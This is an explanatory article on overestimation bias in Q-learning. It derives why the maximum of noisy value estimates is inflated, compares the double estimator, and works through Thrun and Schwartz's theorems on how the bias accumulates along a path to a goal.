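# Overestimation bias in Q-learning: why noisy value estimates are inflated and how the errors accumulate

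## Q-learning and what it means to overestimate a value

Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, is a method for learning by trial and error which action to take in each situation. It is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, receives numerical rewards for its actions and learns to maximise them. A Q-learning agent estimates the future reward that each action leads to. It updates each estimate partly from its largest estimate for the situation that follows. When the estimates contain errors, the largest one tends to be too high, and this is the overestimation bias of Q-learning. Because later updates build on earlier ones, the excess can spread.

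### A problem with two decisions

Researchers usually state the learning problem as a Markov decision process. In a state s, the agent takes an action a, receives a reward r and moves to a next state s′. The probabilities of r and s′ depend only on s and a, and the agent does not know them in advance. A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or a probability for each action. The agent tries to find a policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards, where each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted sum of 1/(1−γ) = 10. The quantity 1/(1−γ), called the effective horizon, roughly measures how many steps ahead rewards still matter.

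An example problem has two states, A and B, and γ = 0.9. In A the agent can stop or go on to B. In B it can choose left or right, and either choice ends the episode.

| State | Action | Reward | What follows | Q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stop | 1 | end | 1 |
| A | go | 0 | state B | 1.8 |
| B | left | 4 or 0, equally likely | end | 2 |
| B | right | 2 or 0, equally likely | end | 1 |

The last column gives the optimal action value Q*(s,a), the expected discounted sum of rewards after taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. The episode ends after a choice in B, so the values there are the average payments. Going on from A earns nothing immediately and leads to B, where the better action is worth 2, so going on is worth 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. This is more than the 1 from the alternative in A, so the optimal policy goes on and then chooses left.

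The same backward step works in any Markov decision process. Its general form is the Bellman optimality equation:

Q*(s,a) = E[ r + γ max_a′ Q*(s′,a′) ]

Here E is the average over possible rewards and next states, and max_a′ is the largest value among the actions a′ available in the next state (zero if the episode is over). For any fixed policy π, the action value Q^π(s,a) is the expected discounted sum of rewards after taking a in s and then following π, and it never exceeds Q*(s,a). For example, under a policy that chooses right in B, going on from A is worth only 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

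### The update

Someone who knew all the probabilities could solve the Bellman equation directly. Q-learning works without them. After each step the agent changes one estimate:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max_a′ Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

The target is r + γ max_a′ Q(s′,a′). This is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, with a single observed reward and next state in place of the average and estimates in place of Q*. The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets what fraction of the way the estimate moves towards the target.

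Suppose all estimates start at zero and α is 0.25. The agent reaches B, chooses left and receives 4. Its estimate for left rises to 0.25 × 4 = 1. In the next episode it goes on from A again. The reward is 0 and the largest estimate in B is now 1, so the target is 0.9 and the estimate for going on rises to 0.225. The agent has learned something about A before the second episode ends. Building a target partly from current estimates is called bootstrapping, and moving an estimate part of the way towards such a target is called a temporal-difference (TD) update.

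In a finite problem where the agent stores one number per state and action, Q-learning converges to Q* with probability one under mild conditions, as van Hasselt notes in *Double Q-learning* (2010). Every action in every state must keep receiving updates, and the step sizes must shrink at a suitable rate. Under those conditions, any overestimation disappears as the estimates converge, though convergence can be slow.

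A learner that only evaluates a fixed policy π needs no maximum. Its target is

r + γ Σ_a′ π(a′|s′) Q(s′,a′)

which averages the next state's estimates, each weighted by the probability that π takes that action. If the errors in those estimates average to zero, so does their contribution to the target. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, point out that Q-learning is the special case in which π is the greedy policy, the one that takes the action with the highest estimated value in each state. The weights then depend on the errors. An action whose estimate happens to be too high is more likely to be the one that counts.

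*Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) isolates the difference in a small experiment that adds normally distributed noise with mean zero to the next-state values inside the target. Q-learning converged faster than SARSA but settled above the optimal values. The noise hardly affected SARSA, which evaluates the policy the agent follows. The contrast is less clear in ordinary use because SARSA agents often follow a policy that mostly takes the highest-valued action, which reintroduces a maximum.

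### Data, tables and networks

Q-learning is an off-policy method, meaning that it learns about one policy from data that another policy gathered. Its target uses the highest estimated value among the possible next actions, whether or not the agent then takes the action with that value. An agent can therefore explore at random, or learn from old records, and still estimate the value of acting well. However, the highest estimate may belong to an action that the data hardly cover, in which case little or nothing has corrected it.

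The two-state problem needs a lookup table with four entries. A video game has far too many screens for a table, so the agent uses function approximation, computing Q(s,a;θ) from a description of the state with a parameterised function such as a neural network. Each update adjusts the parameters θ to move Q(s,a;θ) towards the target, which also changes the estimates for other states and actions. This lets the learner generalise, but it can also spread an error from one estimate to others. The guarantee that Q-learning converges with a table does not extend to function approximation.

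Two devices stabilize Q-learning with deep networks. A replay buffer stores past transitions (state, action, reward, next state), from which the learner draws random batches so it does not train only on the most recent ones. A target network is a delayed copy of the value network that supplies the estimates in the target, so the target does not move with every update. In the Atari experiments in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015), the buffer held a million transitions and the learner refreshed the target network every 10,000 steps. Neither device removes the maximum from the target, but according to *ADDQ* (2025), the target network does reduce overestimation somewhat, although its inventors added it to reduce overfitting.

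### Random error, bias and overestimation

If the agent has tried each action in state B exactly once, with a step size of 1 for the first try, each estimate equals the one payment received. The estimate for left is then equally likely to be 4 or 0, while the true value is 2. It is always wrong by 2, but the errors average to zero over many repetitions of the experiment. The error is therefore random, and the estimate is unbiased. The same holds for right.

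The larger of the two estimates behaves differently. There are four equally likely outcomes:

| Estimate for left | Estimate for right | Larger estimate | True value of the greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 (tie, broken at random) |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| average 2 | average 1 | average 2.5 | average 1.625 |

The expected maximum is 2.5, while the maximum of the expected values is 2. The difference, 0.5, is the maximisation bias, and it arises even though both estimates are unbiased. The target for going on from A is therefore also too high, averaging 0.9 × 2.5 = 2.25 instead of the correct 1.8. "Expected" here means an average over all possible runs of the same experiment, which van Hasselt distinguishes from the other average in reinforcement learning, over possible next states. In a single run the maximum can easily be too low, as in the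 first row.

Overestimation is a broader term. It means that a learned value is above the true value, for whatever reason. After one lucky reward of 4, the estimate for left is too high, even though no maximum was involved. A programmer can also cause overestimation on purpose by starting all the estimates high so that the agent tries everything. Conversely, a biased maximum can raise an estimate without making it an overestimate. In the run that began from zero, the estimate for going on from A had reached only 0.225, so far below its true value that a biased maximum would have raised it but still left it too low. An overestimate therefore does not by itself prove that the maximum caused it. To show that, an experiment has to change only the maximum or use a setting where the size of the bias is known.

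Overestimation does damage only when the errors differ between states or actions. Van Hasselt and colleagues observe that if every value were too high by the same amount, the actions would keep the same order and the greedy policy would not change.

### Two meanings of the true value

"Above the true value" can mean above Q* or above the value of the current greedy policy, which is what the agent would collect if it stopped learning and acted on its present estimates. In the table above, the larger estimate in B on average exceeds the optimal value by 0.5 and the value of the greedy choice by 0.875.

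The two measures of error can even have opposite signs. Suppose the agent tries each action in B four times and estimates its value as the average reward. Left gives a reward once, so its estimate is 1. Right gives a reward three times, so its estimate is 1.5. Once the estimate for going on from A has settled at its target, it is 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35. This is 0.45 below Q*, which is 1.8. But the greedy policy now chooses right in B, and under that policy going on from A is worth only 0.9, so the same estimate is 0.45 too high. The agent goes on and receives 0.9 on average, when it could have stopped in A for 1.

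A simple identity connects the two measures:

estimate − greedy policy's value = (estimate − Q*) + (Q* − greedy policy's value)

The last bracket is what the agent loses by following a suboptimal policy, and it is never negative. An estimate above Q* is therefore also above the greedy policy's value, but an estimate can exceed the greedy policy's value without exceeding Q*. A large gap between predicted and actual reward can come from inflated estimates, a poor policy, or both.

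The reference value used to define overestimation depends mostly on what researchers can compute. Q* suits proofs because it stays fixed while the estimates change. *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning* (Lee, 2026) uses it, describing overestimation as learned values that exceed the true optimal ones. In Atari games Q* is unknown, but researchers can estimate the value of the learned policy by letting the trained agent play and adding up its discounted rewards. Nagarajan and colleagues accordingly define overestimation as an estimate above the value of the greedy policy. Van Hasselt and colleagues use Q* in their theorems and the value of the learned policy in their Atari experiments, so the overestimation figures in the two parts of their paper are not directly comparable.

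### From Watkins to deep networks

Watkins came to Q-learning through animal learning. A short memoir, Watkins, *Turing Award 2025*, traces the work to a 1987 flight home from a workshop in California and a 1983 paper by Andrew Barto, Richard Sutton and Charles Anderson on learning to balance a pole. Watkins wanted a theory that would explain why their algorithm worked, and found one in a 1962 textbook on dynamic programming, the standard way to compute optimal policies when all the probabilities are known. The new idea was to let an agent do that computation piece by piece, from experience, as it acts. Watkins's Cambridge thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards* (1989), presented the method as a plausible model of how animals might learn efficient behaviour. The thesis included a convergence proof, but Peter Dayan, then a graduate student in Edinburgh, pointed out that it did not establish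 convergence with probability one. Watkins and Dayan published a corrected proof in 1992.

That proof covered lookup tables. People who replaced the table with a neural network reported some successes and many failures, including some where the network could represent a good value function. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, identified systematic overestimation as a main source of these failures. They argued that a function approximator adds noise to the values, that taking the maximum turns zero-mean noise into an error with a positive mean, and that repeated updates can then put actions in the wrong order. They also calculated how large the error can be in a single update. Boyan and Moore (1994), in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, showed more generally that dynamic programming with function approximation can produce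 an entirely wrong policy even in benign cases.

Thrun and Schwartz had attributed the overestimation to function approximation. In 2010 van Hasselt showed that Q-learning also overestimates values stored in a lookup table when rewards are random. He connected the effect to the winner's curse, the tendency of the winning bidder in an auction to have overvalued the prize. In the same paper, he proposed Double Q-learning, which chooses the best action with one set of estimates and takes its value from another.

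The question became pressing again in 2015, when Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the deep Q-network (DQN), which combined Q-learning with a deep neural network and reached human-level scores on many Atari games. Van Hasselt and colleagues found that DQN substantially overestimated values in some of these games, even though the games are deterministic and the network is flexible, which should have limited errors from random rewards and crude approximation. They argued that inaccurate estimates can cause overestimation whether they come from noise, a poor fit or unfinished learning, and that any learner has inaccurate estimates while it is still learning.

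## Theory: why the largest of several noisy estimates is too high

In the two-state problem, trying each action in B once gave a maximisation bias of 0.5. Maximisation bias also appears with other payments, any number of actions and almost any kind of random error, and the proof is short.

### Jensen's inequality

Consider a single state with n actions. Let Q_a be the learner's estimate for action a, which varies from one run of the experiment to the next, and let μ_a = E[Q_a] be its average over runs. Suppose the estimates are unbiased, so that μ_a is also the optimal action value Q* of action a. The maximisation bias is then

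E[max_a Q_a] − max_a μ_a

The proof that this is never negative rests on convexity. A function f is convex if, for any inputs x and y and any weight λ between 0 and 1,

f(λx + (1−λ)y) ≤ λf(x) + (1−λ)f(y)

The value of a convex function f at the average of two inputs is at most the average of its values at those inputs. Jensen's inequality, from 1906, extends this to any random input X, giving E[f(X)] ≥ f(E[X]).

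The maximum of n numbers is a convex function of those numbers. To see this, take two lists x and y. For every action a, x_a is at most max x and y_a is at most max y, so

λx_a + (1−λ)y_a ≤ λ max x + (1−λ) max y

This holds for every a, including the one with the largest left-hand side, and that is the definition of convexity. Putting the list of estimates in place of X gives

E[max_a Q_a] ≥ max_a E[Q_a] = max_a μ_a

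Suppose the estimates for two actions are equally likely to be (3, 1) or (1, 3). Each action's estimate averages 2, so the maximum of the averages is 2. But the larger estimate is 3 in both cases, so the average of the maximum is 3.

Thrun and Schwartz found the effect by direct integration and did not mention Jensen's inequality. Van Hasselt connected the two in 2010. His doctoral thesis, *Insights in Reinforcement Learning* (2011), makes the same connection in a fuller treatment that includes a proof, though it misprints "convex" as "concave".

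### When the bias is zero

A second argument does not need Jensen's inequality and also shows when the two sides are equal. Let b be an action with the highest true value. In every run the largest estimate is at least Q_b, so the difference max_a Q_a − Q_b is never negative. Its average over runs is the maximisation bias, because Q_b averages max_a μ_a. A quantity that is never negative can average zero only if it is zero with probability one, so the bias vanishes only when the best action always has the highest estimate. If several actions tie for best, zero bias requires all of them to share the highest estimate in every run.

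*Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (van Hasselt, 2013) proves this condition in general. An earlier theorem by James Smith and Robert Winkler did not allow for ties or show that the condition is necessary.

The thesis illustrates this condition with two ordinary dice, each with an expected value of 3.5. The higher of the two rolls is about 4.47 on average, so the bias is almost 1. If one die instead has a six on every side, the bias is zero, even though the other die is still random, because no roll can exceed six. If the fixed die has a four on every side, the bias is 0.5. Four is the higher true value, and the learner knows it exactly, but the ordinary die shows five or six a third of the time, so the higher roll averages 4.5. The largest estimate can therefore be too high on average even when the learner knows the value of the best action exactly, if the estimates for worse actions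 are noisy enough to exceed it.

Maximisation bias depends only on differences between the actions' errors, so an error that all actions share adds none. If each estimate is μ_a + Z, with the same random Z for every action, then the largest estimate is max_a μ_a + Z. If Z averages zero, the largest estimate is correct on average. If Z averages 1, the largest estimate is too high by 1 on average, but so is every other estimate, and taking the maximum adds nothing to this overestimation.

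### Uniform errors

Jensen's inequality gives the direction of the bias but not its size. Thrun and Schwartz calculated the size for a simple case. They assumed that all n actions in the next state have the same true value q, and that each estimate is q plus an independent error, uniformly distributed between −e and e. The largest estimate is then q plus the largest error.

We first find the distribution of the largest error. The largest error is at most x exactly when all n errors are. Each error is at most x with probability y = (x + e)/(2e), the fraction of the interval below x. Since the errors are independent, the largest is at most x with probability yⁿ.

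The derivative of yⁿ is n yⁿ⁻¹, and this is the probability density of the largest error's position in the interval, measured from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. The average position is

∫₀¹ y · n yⁿ⁻¹ dy = n/(n+1)

A position y corresponds to an error of 2ey − e. The average largest error is therefore

c = 2e · n/(n+1) − e = e(n−1)/(n+1)

With discounting, the Q-learning target is therefore too high by γc on average.

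With e = 0.1 and five actions, c = 0.1 × 4/6, or about 0.067. If γ is 0.9, the target is too high by 0.06 on average, whereas a single estimate is off by 0.05 on average, in either direction. With two actions c falls to 0.033, and with many actions it approaches 0.1, because the largest of many errors is nearly always close to the top of the interval.

Thrun and Schwartz add as a corollary that when the true values differ, the average excess in the target lies between 0 and γc. The lower limit again follows from Jensen's inequality. The upper limit holds because the largest sum of a true value and an error cannot exceed the largest true value plus the largest error. This argument works for any error distribution, as long as it is the same whether the true values are equal or different, so the average excess is greatest when all actions have equal value.

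The bias shrinks quickly as the true values move apart. Van Hasselt's thesis derives the bias for two actions whose errors are uniform on an interval of width 2e. If the gap between the true values is a fraction D of that width, the bias is 2e(1−D)³/6 for D up to 1. With e = 0.1, the bias is 0.033 when the true values are equal, 0.004 when they differ by 0.1, and zero when they differ by 0.2, at which point the two ranges of possible estimates no longer overlap.

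Thrun and Schwartz used this to predict where the problem would be serious. They expected a bias close to the maximum in fine-grained navigation, where many movements lead to about equally good places. They expected it to be closer to zero in board games, where usually only a few moves are good.

### Normal errors and the number of actions

Errors that come from averaging many rewards are closer to a normal distribution. For n actions of equal value with independent normal errors of standard deviation σ, the same reasoning gives

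bias = σ n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For two actions the integral gives σ/√π, or about 0.56σ. For larger n it usually has to be computed numerically. The table compares uniform and normal errors with the same standard deviation of 1.

| Actions | Uniform errors | Normal errors | Largest possible bias |
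|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.15 | 1.16 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.42 | 1.54 | 3 |
| 100 | 1.70 | 2.51 | 9.9 |
| 1,000 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 31.6 |

The shape of the error distribution has little effect on the bias with up to ten actions but a large effect with a thousand, because a uniform error cannot exceed 1.73 standard deviations, while a normal error has no upper limit. Even with normal errors, the bias grows slowly, only about doubling from ten actions to a thousand.

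The last column is σ√(n−1), a bound that Terje Aven published in 1985 and van Hasselt quotes. It holds for any errors with standard deviation σ, whether or not they are independent. The bias reaches this bound if, in each run, one action drawn at random gets an error of σ√(n−1) and every other action gets −σ/√(n−1). Each action's error then averages zero and has standard deviation σ, but the largest estimate is too high by σ√(n−1) every time. Real errors are unlikely to follow this pattern, so the bound is usually far above the actual bias.

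More data reduces the bias, but slowly when actions are equally good. The standard deviation of an average of N rewards is proportional to 1/√N, and so is the bias, so halving the bias takes four times as many samples. In one of van Hasselt's 2013 simulations, a website shows 1,000 advertisements to 100 visitors each, and every advertisement has a true click rate of 50%. The standard deviation of each observed rate is 5 percentage points, so according to the table, the highest should be about 3.24 × 5 = 16 points too high. In the simulation, it was more than 15 points too high. When one action is clearly better than the rest, more data reduces the bias much faster, because the best action soon has the highest estimate nearly every time.

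### Two actions with a gap and correlated errors

For two actions with normal errors there is an exact formula that covers both unequal values and correlated errors. Suppose the better action's true value exceeds the other's by d, each error has standard deviation σ, and the correlation between the errors is ρ. The estimate for the better action minus the estimate for the worse one is normal with mean d and standard deviation

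θ = σ√(2(1−ρ))

The larger estimate equals the better action's estimate, plus whatever amount the worse action's estimate exceeds it by, if any. The average of that excess is the maximisation bias:

bias = θφ(d/θ) − dΦ(−d/θ)

If d = 1, σ = 1 and the errors are independent, then θ is 1.41, the first term is 0.44 and the second is 0.24, so the bias is 0.20. This is much less than the 0.56 for two equally good actions with the same noise.

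The first term is the average amount by which the chosen action's estimate exceeds that action's true value. The second term is the average loss from picking the wrong action. The worse action gets the higher estimate with probability Φ(−d/θ), here 24%, and choosing it reduces the true value by d. On average, the largest estimate is thus 0.20 above Q* for the best action but 0.44 above the true value of the action that the learner would pick. The difference of 0.24 is the average loss from a suboptimal choice, as in the identity that connects the two measures of overestimation.

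Correlation affects the bias only through θ. With equal true values the formula reduces to σ√((1−ρ)/π), so the bias falls from 0.56 for independent errors to 0.40 at a correlation of 0.5 and 0.18 at 0.9. At a correlation of 1 the errors are identical and the bias is zero. Negative correlation raises the bias to as much as 0.80. The bias also scales with √(1−ρ) for any number of equally good actions if every pair of errors has the same non-negative correlation ρ. Each error is then the sum of a shared part and an independent part, and only the independent part, whose standard deviation is σ√(1−ρ), contributes to the bias. With ten actions, a correlation of 0.9 reduces the bias from 1.54 to 0.49.

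Dependence between errors matters for neural networks, where one set of parameters produces the estimates for all actions. Thrun and Schwartz noted that errors from function approximation are generally not independent, and that the effect of the dependence is hard to quantify. Their formula can therefore be quite inaccurate for a real network, even if the individual errors have the size it assumes.

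### A lower bound without independence

Van Hasselt and colleagues proved a result in 2015 that avoids assumptions about distributions altogether. Suppose all n actions in a state have the same optimal value V. Let Y_a = Q_a − V be the error for action a, and suppose that in this one set of estimates the errors sum to zero but are not all zero. If C is the average of their squares, then

max_a Q_a ≥ V + √(C/(n−1))

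Every set of estimates that meets the conditions has a maximum that is too high by at least this much, whatever the source of the errors. The result does not depend on averaging over runs.

Their proof is by contradiction, but a shorter one is possible. Let M be the largest error, and let g_a = M − Y_a be the amount by which each error falls short of it. The shortfalls are never negative. Because the errors sum to zero, the shortfalls sum to nM and their squares sum to nM² + nC. For non-negative numbers, the sum of the squares is at most the square of the sum, so

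nM² + nC ≤ n²M²

Dividing by n and rearranging gives C ≤ (n−1)M². Since M cannot be negative, it must be at least √(C/(n−1)).

Equality holds only if all but one of the shortfalls are zero. For example, if four estimates are 0.05 too high and the fifth is 0.2 too low, then C is 0.01 and the bound is √(0.01/4) = 0.05, which equals the excess in the maximum. If the signs are reversed, so that one estimate is 0.2 too high and four are 0.05 too low, C is the same but the maximum is 0.2 too high, the most possible for this C and n.

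The bound falls as the number of actions grows, which seems to contradict the table above. Van Hasselt and colleagues explain that the bound describes the most favourable arrangement of errors, which becomes more unusual as n increases. In their simulation with independent normal errors, the average excess rose with the number of actions.

The two conditions are also restrictive. Even if the estimates are unbiased, the errors of the different actions need not sum to zero in a single run. In the first row of the table for state B, both estimates were too low, and so was the maximum. If the errors in a state average m, the argument still works with the errors measured from m, but the bound shifts by m, and a sufficiently negative m cancels the excess. The maximum can also be too low when the true values differ. For example, if two actions are worth 1 and 0 and their estimates are 0.9 and 0.1,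 the errors sum to zero but the maximum is too low. The theorem therefore shows that overestimation requires neither independence nor random rewards, but not that inaccurate estimates always lead to it.

### The double estimator

The largest estimate is too high because the same errors affect both the choice of action and the value it is given. Van Hasselt's double estimator separates these two steps by using two independent sets of unbiased estimates, A and B, for instance from separate halves of the data. The learner finds the action a* with the highest estimate in A and uses that action's estimate in B.

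Because the sets are independent, the fact that a* won in A carries no information about its error in B. If a* is action j, its estimate in B still averages μ_j. Over all runs the double estimator therefore averages

E[B_a*] = Σ_j P(a* = j) μ_j

This is a weighted average of the true values, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. The bias is therefore zero or negative, and it is negative exactly when there is some chance that A picks a suboptimal action.

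If we throw both dice, pick the higher one and throw it again, the second throw averages 3.5, which is correct. In state B of the two-state problem, a second independent try of the chosen action would give an average reward of 1.625, the average in the table's last column. The double estimator is too low by 0.375 there, whereas the largest estimate was too high by 0.5.

For two actions with independent normal errors, the double estimator's bias is −dΦ(−d/θ), the expected loss from picking the wrong action. In the example with d = 1 and σ = 1, the bias is −0.24. The next table gives both biases for other values of the gap d, with the same noise in every estimate.

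| Gap between true values | Chance of picking the worse action | Bias of the largest estimate | Bias of the double estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | +0.56 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 36% | +0.35 | −0.18 |
| 1 | 24% | +0.20 | −0.24 |
| 2 | 8% | +0.05 | −0.16 |
| 3 | 2% | +0.01 | −0.05 |

With no gap the double estimator is better, since a wrong choice is impossible. Its bias is worst at a gap of about 1, where wrong choices are both common and serious, and from that gap upward its bias is larger in magnitude than that of the simple maximum. The comparison also favors the double estimator by giving it two sets of estimates. If both methods have the same amount of data, the double estimator has to split its share, which makes each set of estimates noisier and increases its bias at a gap of 1 to −0.31.

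The contrast is even starker with an ordinary die and one that always shows six. The simple maximum always gives the correct value, six. The double estimator selects the ordinary die when both dice show six and the learner breaks the tie in favour of the ordinary one. This happens once in twelve throws and lowers the average estimate to 5.79.

Double Q-learning applies the double estimator to the target, so comparing it with ordinary Q-learning is a useful test of the role of the maximum. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of removing the positive bias, because Double Q-learning can also add a negative bias.

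### No estimator is unbiased everywhere

Mannor and colleagues claimed in 2007 that splitting the data removes the bias. Van Hasselt corrected this in his thesis and guessed that no method could remove the bias in general. In 2013 he reported that statisticians had already proved this. Saul Blumenthal and Arthur Cohen showed in 1968 that no estimator of the larger of two normal means is unbiased for all possible means, and a 1985 paper extended the result to more variables and many other distributions.

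With a fixed amount of data and normal noise, an estimator's average is a smooth function of the true values, because the noise blurs any sharp edge in the estimator. The larger of two true values is not a smooth function of them. If one action is worth 0 and the other's value rises steadily from −1 to 1, the larger value stays at 0 and then abruptly starts to rise. A smooth curve cannot exactly match a line with such a corner, so any estimator of the larger value must be biased for some true values.

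An estimator can still be unbiased for particular true values, as the double estimator is when all actions are equally good. A designer can choose the sign of the bias and the true values for which it occurs, but changing the sign can make the bias larger. The 2013 paper studies cross-validation, which generalises the double estimator by splitting the data into several parts and rotating their roles, and proves that in some problems every version of it has a larger bias than the simple maximum.

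A second advertising simulation used 300,000 visitors and true click rates spread evenly between 2% and 5%. With 30 advertisements, the simple maximum was the most accurate of the methods tested, but with 3,000 it was the least accurate. More advertisements mean fewer visitors for each and smaller gaps between neighbouring click rates, so the problem comes closer to the worst case, in which all the values are equal.

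### The optimizer's curse and the winner's curse

The same problem arises in decision analysis, without any learning algorithm. A company that estimates the profit of several projects and picks the highest will, on average, earn less than it estimated, even if each estimate is unbiased. Smith and Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. They measured it by expected disappointment, the average amount by which the chosen option's estimate exceeds its true value. In reinforcement learning, this corresponds to overestimation relative to the true value of the greedy action.

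The size of the overestimate depends considerably on whether the largest estimate is compared with the true value of the chosen option or that of the best option. Smith and Winkler simulated three options with independent normal errors of standard deviation 1. If all three are equally good, the expected disappointment is 0.85. The original paper reported that it fell to 0.22 when the true values were spaced 1 apart and to 0.05 when they were spaced 2 apart. Smith and Winkler replaced these figures with 0.54 and 0.21 in *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (2007), which they attributed to an error in the simulation model. The withdrawn figures closely match the average amount by which the largest estimate exceeds the best option's true value, so the original simulation may have compared the estimate with the best option instead of the chosen one.

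They proposed a Bayesian remedy, which starts from a belief about how true values are distributed and pulls every estimate towards it. Suppose the true values of three options come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the errors have the same standard deviation. The highest estimate then averages 1.20, but that option's true value averages only 0.60. Applying Bayes' rule here halves every estimate, which removes the expected disappointment. This does not contradict the impossibility result, because the correction is right on average over problems drawn from that distribution but can be wrong for any particular set of true values. It also depends on the assumed distribution being correct.

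The winner's curse is similar, except that the estimates come from competing bidders instead of a single learner. If the prize is worth the same to every bidder, as an oil field might be to several companies, all the bidders are estimating the same true value, and the bias is largest.

In a one-off decision, the curse need not make the choice any worse. If all the estimates are equally noisy and nothing else distinguishes the options, picking the highest is still sensible, and only the forecast is too optimistic. The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) describes what happens when the forecast is used in a further calculation. In its example of a decision tree, chance first determines the situation, and a decision-maker then picks whichever of two options has the higher estimate. To value the whole tree, an analyst averages the estimates of the chosen options over all situations. Averaging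 reduces the random errors but leaves the bias, because no situation has a negative average excess to offset the positive ones. If the tree had only chance events, or only choices between known payoffs, the analyst could combine all its steps into a single average or a single maximum. The Bellman optimality equation alternates averages and maxima, so they cannot be combined in this way, and each further decision can add its own bias.

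## Theory: how the bias accumulates when updates are repeated

With five equally good actions and errors of up to 0.1 in either direction, the largest estimate is too high by only c = 0.067 on average. Q-learning then includes this excess in the estimate for the previous state. The next update passes it back one more state and adds a new excess, so the total can grow to many times c.

### A path to a goal

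Thrun and Schwartz studied the accumulation in a deterministic problem where the agent receives a reward of 1 for entering a goal and nothing before that. Let s_0, s_1, …, s_L be the states on a shortest path, where the right action in s_L enters the goal, and let q_i be the average learned value of the right action in s_i. The episode ends at the goal, so the last target contains no maximum and q_L is exactly 1. In every other state on the path, suppose that the largest estimate in the next state is too high by c on average. Then

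q_i = γ(q_(i+1) + c)

One step before s_L this gives γ + γc, and two steps before it gives γ² + γc + γ²c. In general, m steps before s_L,

q_(L−m) = γ^m + c(γ + γ² + … + γ^m) = γ^m + γc(1−γ^m)/(1−γ)

The first term is the true value and the second is the accumulated bias. As m grows, the bias approaches

B = γc/(1−γ)

With c = 0.067, B is 0.6 for γ = 0.9 and 6.6 for γ = 0.99. No true value in this problem exceeds 1, and no single error exceeds 0.1.

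This growth depends on bootstrapping. If the target contained k actual rewards before the first estimate, and the agent followed the optimal path for those k steps, the excess would be added only once every k steps. The limit would be γ^k c/(1−γ^k), which for γ = 0.99 and k = 10 is 0.63 instead of 6.6. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expected less overestimation from TD(λ), which mixes targets with different numbers of actual rewards.

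### When the order of values reverses

The solution of the recursion is a weighted average of the goal reward and the limit B:

q_(L−m) = γ^m · 1 + (1−γ^m) · B

The learned value is close to 1 near the goal and close to B far from it. The table shows both cases for c = 0.067.

| Steps before s_L | True value, γ = 0.9 | Learned value, γ = 0.9 | True value, γ = 0.99 | Learned value, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
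| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.06 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 1.27 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 2.02 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 3.21 |

With γ = 0.9, the learned values are too high but still fall with distance from the goal. With γ = 0.99, they rise with distance, so an agent that compares neighbouring positions would walk away from the goal.

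The order reverses when B exceeds the goal reward of 1. Since γc/(1−γ) > 1 is the same condition as γ(1+c) > 1, this happens for

γ > 1/(1+c)

By Thrun and Schwartz's Theorem 1, Q-learning is expected to fail above this discount factor if the learner overestimates by c at every step of an optimal path. For c = 0.067 the threshold is 0.9375, and at that discount factor all the learned values on the path equal 1.

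The theorem assumes a worst case that cannot hold exactly in states where the choice of action matters, because the excess reaches c only if all actions in a state have the same true value. But a long horizon comes close to this case. If γ = 0.99, stepping towards the goal is worth only about 2% more than stepping away from it, because stepping away delays reaching the goal by two more steps. For two actions whose values differ by 0.02, with errors of up to 0.1, the formula for uniform errors gives an average excess of 0.024, compared with 0.033 for equal values. A discount factor close to 1 therefore makes the bias accumulate over more steps and also makes the actions harder to tell apart.

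### One inflated value among correct ones

Thrun and Schwartz's other two theorems assume that the learner already has the correct values everywhere on the path except in s_0. The correct values in s_0 and s_1 are γ^L and γ^(L−1). The next update in s_0 adds an average excess of γc, so the two values stay in order only if

γ^(L−1) − γ^L ≥ γc

Theorem 3 states that Q-learning is expected to fail if this condition does not hold.

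Surprisingly, this condition is stricter than that of Theorem 1. For example, with L = 8, γ = 0.9 and c = 0.067, the correct values are 0.430 in s_0 and 0.478 in s_1, and the update raises the value in s_0 to 0.490, above the value in s_1. If the recursion had already inflated the whole path, the values would be 0.772 and 0.791, still in the right order. The errors are much larger in this case, but most of the excess is common to both states.

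Dividing the condition by γ gives γ^(L−2)(1−γ) ≥ c. For a path of more than two steps, the left-hand side is small both when γ is close to 0, because the reward has almost vanished by the time it reaches s_0, and when γ is close to 1, because one more step of delay hardly matters. Its derivative is zero at γ = (L−2)/(L−1), where it reaches its largest value, (L−2)^(L−2)/(L−1)^(L−1). If c is larger than that, no discount factor works. Substituting c = e(n−1)/(n+1) gives Theorem 2, which states that failure is expected if

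e > (n+1)/(n−1) · (L−2)^(L−2)/(L−1)^(L−1)

The next table lists this limit on the error e for several path lengths, with the discount factor that allows it.

| Path length L | Best γ | 2 actions | 5 actions | Unlimited actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.889 | 0.130 | 0.065 | 0.043 |
| 20 | 0.947 | 0.060 | 0.030 | 0.020 |
| 60 | 0.983 | 0.0189 | 0.0094 | 0.0063 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.0112 | 0.0056 | 0.0037 |
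| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.0011 | 0.0006 | 0.0004 |

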